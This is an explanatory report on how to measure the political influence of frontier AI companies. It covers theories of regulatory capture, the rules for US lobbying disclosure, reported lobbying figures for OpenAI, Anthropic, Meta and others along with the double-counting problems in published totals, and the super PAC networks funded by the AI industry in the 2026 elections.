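# Measuring the political influence of frontier AI companies over time

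## What counts as political influence, and when is it regulatory capture?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Governments are deciding how to regulate these models, and the companies try to shape the decisions. They lobby legislators, pay for election campaigns, hire former officials, fund research and send engineers to the committees that write technical standards. It is hard to establish how much difference these efforts make and whether their effect is growing.

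Political influence is a change in what government does that would not have happened without the company's action. Measuring it means comparing what government did with what it would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. A US lobbying report gives a dollar figure for spending, but no document records what a bill would have contained without the lobbying.

A company can use its resources to gain access to officials, access may alter a policy decision, and the decision then affects the public. Different data cover different stages of this process. Lobbying reports, campaign-finance filings and grant records cover resources. Meeting registers, witness lists, job moves and the membership of standards committees cover access. Bills, amendments and final rules show the decisions, and researchers can compare them with what a company asked for, a measure known as preference attainment. The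 effects appear in prices, accidents and market concentration, usually years later and with many other causes mixed in. These sources describe each stage separately, but influence is the effect of access on decisions. If a company doubles its lobbying budget, for example, that is good evidence that it wants more from government but weak evidence that government has changed its position.

### Influence, leverage and capture

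Leverage is the resources and position that let a company exert influence, whether or not it uses them. A company that sells the only model a defence ministry wants to buy has plenty of leverage even in a year when it asks the government for nothing.

Regulatory capture is narrower than influence because it adds a judgement about the result. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) is stricter. It requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, and that the industry bring this about through its own intent and action. It also says that anyone alleging capture should show evidence for each element. A single bad exemption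 could meet the first definition but not the second. The looser definition suits a young field, which has little regulation to divert repeatedly, but it also makes capture easier to allege.

Lobbying spending and counts of participation can both mislead as measures of political influence. If a company lobbies hard against a bill that passes unchanged, it has used its leverage but had no influence on that bill, yet any ranking by spending would place it high. Participation counts have the same problem. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main US regulator of national banks, proposed two rules to free those banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) recounts that the vast majority of the letters that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the agency changed some details and kept the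 core. Real lobbying defeats are seldom as complete as the hypothetical one above. A company that loses the final vote may still have influenced the bill by raising a threshold or narrowing a definition.

If a company lobbies for a rule that benefits the public and wins, it has exercised influence without capturing the regulator. Wei and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and add that regulators need industry's technical knowledge, especially in AI. But the same rule can serve the public and put competitors at a disadvantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of an essay by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the example of US drug approval, where proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. A former congressional staffer described an AI version to Wei and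 colleagues, in which large companies ask for their existing practices to become law, so that they need to invest little more while competitors have to catch up.

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Carpenter and Moss's book, treats capture as a matter of degree. Let *B* be a rule's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that justifies having the rule. Without capture, the rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ η. Capture is weak as long as *B* − *K* − *C* stays above η, and strong once it falls below. If benefits are 100, costs are 60 and the threshold is zero, a loophole that causes a loss of 30 leaves the rule worth keeping, but a loss of 50 means the public would be better off without it. Nobody has such numbers for an AI rule, but the distinction shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that government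 should scrap a rule just because industry shaped it in its own favor.

Finally, a company may get the policy it wants without lobbying. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to US broadcasters, which spared existing stations new competition, and the decision became a textbook example of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record and found no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, explained why it is easy to mistake a benefit for evidence of capture. All regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. The case is harder when officials favour a company unasked because government depends on its investment, products or expertise. This is structural power, and it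 belongs under leverage because the company has taken no action.

Any claim of capture also needs a standard for the public interest, and there is no agreed standard in AI policy. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts agreed less on the other goals, which included innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the statutes a legislature has passed as the standard. That works when an agency neglects to enforce its own law, but it doesn't help when the dispute is over whether to pass a law, as it often is in AI.

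### Rules that keep rivals out, and rules made too weak

The economic theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state has the power to compel, which no firm has, and an industry can seek to use that power in four ways: to obtain subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitutes for its products (or promote complements), and fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry.

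Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain why politicians would supply regulation that benefits a few firms. The firms have every reason to organise for it, while the costs fall on voters who have little incentive to learn about the policy or punish anyone for it. The firms reward the politicians who support them with campaign money, jobs and help in turning out the vote.

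Stigler's best-known test of the theory concerned state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He related each state's limit to the number of trucks on its farms, the average length of its railroad hauls and the quality of its roads. Limits were looser where farmers had more trucks and tighter where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The results fit the theory, but they also fit a rival explanation from Carpenter that Carrigan and Coglianese report. Thinly populated states have long railroad hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a government that cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern. Anyone who correlates AI companies' interests with AI rules will have the same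 problem.

Events also counted against the strong form of the theory. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing barriers that the theory predicted incumbents would defend, and had adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules over industry's opposition. Later accounts therefore also covered rules that are too weak. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which organised firms make regulation less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend, whether in the text of a rule or in its enforcement. They think industry pressure of this kind is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand regulation. They also quote a 2006 review in which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó called empirical work on capture's causes and consequences scarce, and they agree that this was still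 broadly true when they wrote.

The legal scholar James Kwak added a route to capture that requires no bargain between regulators and industry. In cultural capture, regulators lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new US consumer finance regulator. One of the institution's executives mistook another person in the room for one of the visitors. That person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak does not treat every such case as capture in the strict sense, because the industry's view may be a reasonable reading of the public interest. Cultural capture is also hard to prove. Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that data on social ties, such as whose children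 go to school together, are hard to find.

AI companies are suspected of seeking both strict rules and weak ones. Critics in Stigler's tradition suspect the leading developers of wanting licences and other demanding rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes this argument about technology-specific law in general, expecting "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would mostly leave AI to existing law on harm, contract and crime. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected instead that companies want weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and another noted that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully,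 a reason that no longer holds.

Some barriers to entry may arise without anyone seeking them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a law applying to models above a fixed technical threshold covers only the leading companies at first. As the technology advances, the law also covers smaller firms, which may be unable to comply. This has the effect Stigler described, but it lacks the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for regulatory capture.

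Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from companies with a stake in the outcome, and their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A dataset should therefore record the amount of influence and its direction in separate columns. Two companies that spend equal sums on opposite sides of a bill both add to the industry's total spending, but may have no net effect on the bill.

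### What experts saw in early 2024

Because most information about industry influence is not public, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most at the time. Direct channels act on policymakers themselves, while indirect ones reach them through academics, the media, private auditors, standards bodies or the public.

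| Channel | Route | How it works | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Direct | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct | Private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Indirect | Research funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Direct | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
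| Status | Direct | Deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Indirect | Sponsored content, joint events, personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Direct | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

The numbers show how many interviews a channel came up in as important, not how far it moved policy, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers. Even so, the ranking is a problem for anyone hoping to measure influence from public records. Agenda-setting, which ranks highest, includes telling officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, or publishing a company safety policy that then becomes the starting point for law, and little of this appears in any filing. Campaign donations, which US law makes public in detail, are in the bottom row.

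Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues cautioned against declaring capture while the policy debates were still going on. These views date from early 2024, when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI yet. One expert said at the time that donations were not a dominant channel of influence but were likely to become one.

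### Which companies to count

Any total depends on whose activity is counted. One advantage of counting only the developers of frontier models is that companies are a stable unit for measurements over many years. Ball similarly recommends regulating the company instead of the model because models change almost weekly while the company persists.

Counting only AI developers leaves out investors, chipmakers, individual executives and trade associations. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor, announced in 2023 that it would fund like-minded candidates. Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers rely on, has policy interests of its own. Executives' personal donations appear under their own names. Spending by trade associations is even harder to attribute. One association spent $25 million on advertisements about beneficial uses of AI, and two experts told Wei and colleagues that larger corporations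 may have more control over what such associations decide. Attributing either all or none of that $25 million to the frontier companies would misstate their part.

Broad counts overstate frontier developers' lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the number of US lobbyists working on AI-related issues rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the 2023 total. "Industry" there covers far more than frontier developers, so the rise could reflect a hospital chain's new interest in AI as easily as OpenAI's. Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby on tax, competition and privacy, so their full lobbying budgets exaggerate what they spend on AI. It is safest to use developers as the core figure, show investors, suppliers, executives and associations on separate lines, and keep the list fixed, since adding a company halfway through a series can create a trend by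 itself.

Political influence is also easier to count in some countries than in others. US lobbyists must file regular public reports. The EU keeps a register of lobbying organisations and publishes senior officials' meetings with them. These records allowed one of the interviewees to say that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission held in 2023. China has no comparable public register, so DeepSeek and Alibaba barely appear in this kind of data, and an international ranking based on it would mostly reflect differences in disclosure laws.

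## What do lobbying disclosures show, and what do they miss?

The United States has the most detailed public record of lobbying by AI companies. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists or their employers to report their spending, issues and contacts every quarter. Most published figures on AI lobbying come from these reports, but the figures often disagree because journalists and watchdogs add up the same reports differently.

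### Who must register, and what they report

Under the law, an individual is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and they spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication with a covered official on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees in the agencies, but few career civil servants. Lobbying activities include both the contacts and the planning and research behind them.

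An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both thresholds date from January 2025 and appear in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), published by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. Inside Political Law (2025) notes that the threshold for firms had last risen in 2013.

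Those sums are so low that the 20% test matters more. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. The first spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The second spends 25% of his on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist under the law, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

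Registered organisations and firms must file within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A report contains:

- an estimate of lobbying income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000
- codes for the general issue areas
- the specific issues, including bill numbers
- the chambers of Congress and the agencies contacted
- the names of the lobbyists, with any covered government post a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years

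A company with its own lobbyists files one report on all its lobbying, and each firm it hires files a separate report on its work for that company. The company's total must include what it paid those firms and the share of its trade-association dues that went to lobbying. Suppose a company spends $700,000 on its own staff and $300,000 on hired firms. Its own report should show the full $1 million, and the firms' reports should show $300,000, so adding all the reports gives $1.3 million and counts the $300,000 twice. If the company has no lobbyists of its own, only the firms file reports, and adding them gives the correct total.

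The Secretary and Clerk review the reports, but only the US Attorney in Washington can enforce the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checks compliance. Its *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 97% of lobbyists who filed new registrations also filed the quarterly report due for their first quarter. Most could document the key elements of their reports. These estimates cover only registered lobbyists, so they cannot show how many other people should have registered.

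### Reported spending from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because LegiList, a website that tabulates the filings, lists each of the company's quarterly reports from the start of 2024. But the list includes both the $910,000 Anthropic first reported for the second quarter of 2025 and the $920,000 in its later amendment, so adding up every row would count that quarter twice.

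For the other companies, the annual totals below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and from PowerMap (2026). PowerMap is a less established source, and the only one here for OpenAI before 2026. Most of the quarterly figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). A dash means none of the sources named in this section gives a figure.

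| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.1 (January–September) | 1.0 | 1.20 | — |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | — |
| Nvidia (supplier) | — | 0.64 | 4.9 | — | 1.25 | — |
| Meta | — | — | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | — | — | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | 9.36 | 2.4 | 2.69 | — |
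| Amazon | — | — | 17.89 | 4.4 | 4.36 | — |

Anthropic's 2023 entry of $210,000 comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Anthropic filed no report of its own for that year, so the figure must be what its hired firms reported. Microsoft's entry for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from The Next Web's statement that its spending rose 13% to $2.69 million in the second quarter.

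OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown quickly from a small base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, according to Financial Times figures that the Norwegian site Digi.no reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta still spends far more than either OpenAI or Anthropic. It spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, nearly twice their combined total, and was again the top spender among the big technology companies in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

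A company's lobbying spending can vary widely from quarter to quarter, so an apparent trend may depend on which quarters are compared. Nvidia's spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to $1.25 million, about twice what Nvidia spent a year earlier but a third less than in the third quarter of 2025.

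### A gap of $1.7 million

In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined for the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million ($7.5 million divided by 1.23). But the figures the press reported in July were $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, or $4.42 million in total. The difference of almost $1.7 million is unexplained.

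Rounding cannot account for the gap. POGO revised the increase from the 22% given in an earlier version of the article, but either percentage implies a second-quarter total above $6 million. There was also a gap in 2025. POGO's 61% implies a total of about $4.7 million for the third quarter of that year. Nvidia reported $1.9 million for that quarter and Anthropic $1.01 million. OpenAI must have reported less than the roughly $1 million it spent in the first quarter of 2026, because that was its record at the time. The three companies therefore reported at most $3.9 million, at least $700,000 less than POGO's figures imply.

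The most likely explanation is double counting, where someone adds the hired firms' reports to company reports that already include the same fees. For example, the Washington Examiner gave Anthropic's spending as $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while Anthropic had reported $1.01 million and $840,000. The newspaper also put Anthropic's spending since 2023 at "just over $5.1 million", while Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025 add up to $3.85 million. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, put the fees of three firms that Anthropic had hired at $620,000, $220,000 and $180,000, apparently up to the third quarter of 2025. Adding those fees and the $260,000 gap between the two fourth-quarter figures to Anthropic's own total gives $5.13 million, which is close enough to the newspaper's total to suggest that it counted the hired firms' fees twice.

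POGO's article does not explain how it built its total, so the case against its figure is weaker. The excess in the second quarter of 2026 is 38% of what the three companies reported themselves. The same excess for Anthropic alone was 31% in the last quarter of 2025, so double counting could plausibly produce an excess of this size. The hired firms' own reports could settle this. If double counting is the whole explanation, the fees they reported from the three companies for the second quarter of 2026 should total about $1.7 million. A company may also have left hired firms out of its own report, in breach of the guidance, in which case it would be correct to add those firms' fees to the company's figure.

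If the same 38% excess applies to the third quarter, the three companies' own reports would total about $5.4 million instead of $7.5 million. Spending still trends upward after this correction. Double counting inflates measured spending, but it distorts the growth rate only if companies shift work between their own staff and hired firms. The safest way to build a series over several years is to use a company's own reports wherever they exist and the hired firms' reports only for earlier periods.

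### How much of the spending is about AI?

A lobbying report gives one dollar figure for the whole quarter, even if it covers dozens of issues. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 listed self-driving cars along with bank capital rules, drug pricing, drones and college transparency. The law does not require the Chamber to report how much it spent on each issue, so readers cannot work out its AI spending from the total.

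Almost everything Anthropic and OpenAI lobby on concerns AI, so their total lobbying spending is a reasonable estimate of what they spend on AI lobbying. For Meta and other companies with wider interests, the total is only an upper limit. There is no reason to think Meta divides its effort equally among the issues it lists, so dividing its spending that way would not give a reliable estimate.

Even when a company specializes in AI, its lobbying total combines spending on different aims. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, on issues including AI legislation, export controls and Defense Department procurement. The procurement issue includes the company's dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. The report doesn't show how much of the money Anthropic spent trying to change rules for the whole industry and how much it spent protecting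 its business with one customer.

The best-known estimate for AI as a whole comes from Bloomberg Government, a news and data service. Its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, a 38% increase on a year earlier. Bloomberg Government had explained its method in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (December 2025), when the total for the first three quarters was almost $92 million. Its analysts searched lobbying firms' reports for a list of keywords and added up all the revenue on the reports that matched.

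This method makes the figure too high in some ways. If a lobbying firm earned $100,000 from a client and mentioned AI once among ten issues, all $100,000 counts. The keywords also include terms well beyond frontier AI, such as "internet of things", "smart glasses" and "autonomous vehicles". But the method also makes the figure too low by leaving out the reports that companies file themselves. It therefore excludes Anthropic's $3.13 million for 2025, except for the part Anthropic paid to hired firms.

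The $130 million also can't be treated as money spent on the AI industry's side, because the firms' clients on AI include Disney and the Association of American Publishers. Axios reported that Disney and the recording industry's trade association lobbied in 2025 on a bill that would make companies liable for distributing unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

A later figure from the same service does not fit the series. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet Bloomberg Government had called the $37.2 million spent in the fourth quarter of that year a record. The two figures are inconsistent under one method, so the keywords or the set of reports probably changed. Joining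 the two series would exaggerate the growth.

### Counting lobbyists, issues and bills

Some organisations count lobbyists instead. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025, almost 170% more than three years earlier. A headcount avoids having to divide up a total, but someone who raised AI in one meeting counts the same as someone who works on nothing else. Like the earlier count that Wei and colleagues cited, Public Citizen's count also extends far beyond the frontier companies, since the whole software and services industry employed only 30% of these lobbyists. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, described them as overwhelmingly working for corporate interests, but corporations take different sides in the argument over AI.

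Counting the lobbyists an individual company discloses is most useful for spotting when the company is building up its lobbying operation. Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2025 listed four in-house lobbyists, according to Legis1. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 listed seven, and Anthropic marked three of them as new.

Anthropic's two reports for the first half of 2026 allow a direct comparison of the measures.

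| Anthropic's own reports | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Lobbyists named | 7 | 7 |
| General issue codes | 3 | 7 |
| Numbered bills | 3 | 12 |
| Agencies and offices contacted outside Congress | White House | White House, Commerce, Treasury |

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 26% from the first quarter to the second and its number of lobbyists did not change, while the number of issue codes it reported more than doubled. The increase in codes reflects a change in reporting more than a change in lobbying, because the four new codes cover health, consumer safety, energy and labour, which Anthropic had listed under broader codes in the first quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter also lists the lobbyists again under each code, so seven people take up 34 lines, and counting lines would overstate the number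 of lobbyists.

The bills and agencies listed are more informative. Listing nine more bills in one quarter suggests a wider legislative agenda, although some of the bills may have been new in Congress. The Commerce Department appeared on the list in the same quarter that it imposed export controls on Anthropic, which then scrambled to negotiate. In this case the lobbying followed the government's action, though people who see spending and policy change together usually assume the lobbying came first. Determining whether companies that lobby more get better results would require evidence on the policies themselves.

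None of these measures shows which side a company took. Filers must name the bill but need not state whether the company supported it, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. For example, Anthropic's entry for the GUARD Act reads "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO noted in the same article that some of the companies favour more oversight. Spending figures cannot settle this, so researchers have to take each company's position from public letters, testimony and draft amendments.

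### What the reports leave out

Under the 20% test, a former official can advise a company on whom to approach and what to argue without registering, as long as they don't contact officials themselves. If the company has its own registered lobbyists, it should include the adviser's fee in its reported total when the advice supports lobbying, but the filing doesn't name the adviser. Bloomberg Government says its figures also leave out advisers who avoid the lobbyist label. Similarly, a registered company must report the cost of sending its chief executive to lobby in Washington, but it doesn't list the executive as a lobbyist unless they meet the 20% test.

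Some conversations with government do not count as lobbying contacts. The law exempts communications that a federal contract, grant, permit or licence requires. An AI company that supplies the Defense Department can therefore hold regular technical discussions with covered officials without reporting them, although an attempt to change policy or win a new contract would still count. Most conversations with career staff are also excluded. These staff are often the people with enough technical knowledge to write the details of a rule, so this omission matters more for AI than for a simpler subject.

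Trade associations can hide who is behind a campaign. An association must name a member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward its lobbying and helps to direct it, unless the association already lists that member on its website. In one example from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, 100 members each pay $30,000 a month toward an association's lobbying. A member that attends the annual meeting and passes on its list of priorities still does not have to be named. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios.

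Trade associations create a second risk of double counting, because members must include the lobbying share of their dues in their own totals. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of 11 companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. Unless Issue One subtracted the dues, it counted some of that money twice.

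State lobbying is a larger omission, since state legislatures have moved faster than Congress on AI. Under the standard method, which Anthropic uses, a company leaves out its spending on lobbying state officials. It also leaves out the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, though it must include the cost of planning them. Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed $25 million in advertising by one association, most of which would be missing for this reason.

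A company may instead use tax-law definitions, which do include state lobbying and appeals to the public. It must then report the full tax figure without subtracting those items. Two companies with identical activities could therefore report different totals, so anyone comparing them should check which method each ticked on the form.

### The EU and UK registers

The European Union's Transparency Register covers more activities than the US law, including events, position papers and communication campaigns aimed at EU institutions, but its spending data are less precise. Companies estimate their costs once a year and report a band instead of an amount. If a band ran from €1 million to €1.25 million, a company at the bottom could raise its spending by almost a quarter without changing its entry, while a much smaller increase could move a company near the top into the next band. Adding up the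 bands gives a range, and a total based on the lower ends can differ a good deal from one based on the midpoints. Annual figures also arrive too late to show a company reacting to a particular vote.

The United Kingdom's statutory register is much narrower. It covers only consultant lobbyists, meaning people who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a paying client. Companies' own staff do not have to register, so OpenAI or Google could run a large policy team in London and appear in the register only through a consultancy it had hired. Consultants name their clients but not their fees, so the register can show that a company used a consultant in a given quarter, but it has no spending figures to compare with the American ones.

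## What does campaign spending reveal about AI companies' influence?

Campaign filings show which side a spender is on more clearly than US lobbying reports, which need not state whether a company supports or opposes a bill. A committee that pays for an election advertisement must name the candidate and state whether it supports or opposes them. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of committees backed by rival AI companies, their leaders or their investors spent more than $60 million on federal races, sometimes against each other. The filings are good evidence of where that money went, but it is hard to infer its effects from them.

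### What the filings record, and where the trail ends

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects data on contributions, independent expenditures and transfers. A contribution is money given to a candidate, party or committee, and the data include larger donors' names, employers and contribution dates. Companies may not contribute to federal candidates, but their executives and employee-funded company committees may, within limits. An independent expenditure pays for advertising for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs, which specialise in independent expenditures, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A transfer moves money from one committee to another.

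Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) is a typical record of campaign spending. The super PAC, which is funded by AI investors, reported $215,803 for direct mail and $100,000 for television advertising concerning Daniel Koh, a candidate in Massachusetts' 6th District. Committees must file these reports within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks before an election, so independent expenditures are among the most timely data on AI money in politics. Committees disclose donors' names later, in periodic reports.

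Transfers between committees can inflate a network's total. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* gives receipts of $5.25 million in 2025 for American Mission, a super PAC that supports Republicans. But $5 million of that came from another super PAC, Leading the Future, in December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Adding the two committees' receipts counts the $5 million twice. The same double counting probably affects Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The page puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million, while the July version, Citation Needed's *Networks*, put it at $75.8 million. The lower figure matches the sum of the named donors' gifts, and the extra $5 million appears under Think Big, which had received transfers from Leading the Future.

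It can also be unclear from the filings who received the money. Think Big's report names the payee as Lantern Production Consultants LLC but does not show who made or broadcast the advertisements. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours tighter campaign-finance law, asked the FEC to act against Think Big and American Mission. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the payees as shell companies set up to conceal how the committees spend their money. According to Birnbaum's summary of the complaint in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), more than 90% of the two committees' spending had gone through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. By late October the sum had passed $30 million, according to The Intercept's figures, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the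 Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Whether this broke the law is for the FEC to decide. Paying through such companies does not affect the totals for each race, but it makes it harder to check whether a super PAC and a campaign are using the same consultants.

The larger gap is in the data on donors. The Leading the Future and Public First networks each include a nonprofit that can spend on politics without publicly naming its donors (Build American AI and Public First Action, respectively). If one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. If it runs advertisements about AI policy that do not urge people to vote for or against anyone, most of that spending does not appear in the FEC's election data.

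### The 2026 networks

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Citation Needed attributes the Brockmans' $25 million to OpenAI, although the money came from the couple as individuals. Of its affiliates, Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, said it would back candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

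Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants stronger safeguards, transparency from developers and more government oversight. It too has one super PAC for each party, plus a bipartisan one. Anthropic is its best-known donor, but the company gave to the nonprofit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its staff gave the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

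Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker from June 2026, classifies them as pro-AI and lists $45 million for American Tech Excellence and $20 million for META California, both dormant at the time. Two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, were active. Most of Meta's campaign activity is therefore missing from the federal data, and measuring it requires state records.

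| Network | Raised, in public filings | Raised, by its own account | Spent on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | over $140 million (April 2026) | $37.6 million in 50 federal races |
| Public First | $12.9 million | over $80 million (June 2026) | $23.3 million in 14 federal races, to 22 October |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | — | $1.9 million, to June |

The networks' own totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). These totals include the nonprofits, which explains much of the difference from the filed totals, but outsiders cannot check them, and a group that hopes to impress legislators has a reason to announce a large number. Public First's filed total of $12.9 million is also too small to cover the $23.3 million its super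 PACs spent, so they must have had another source of money. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* lists about $24.3 million going to the same three committees, which would cover the spending. Even if that higher figure is right, more than $55 million of what Public First announced does not appear in the federal filings, nor does about $64 million of what Leading the Future announced.

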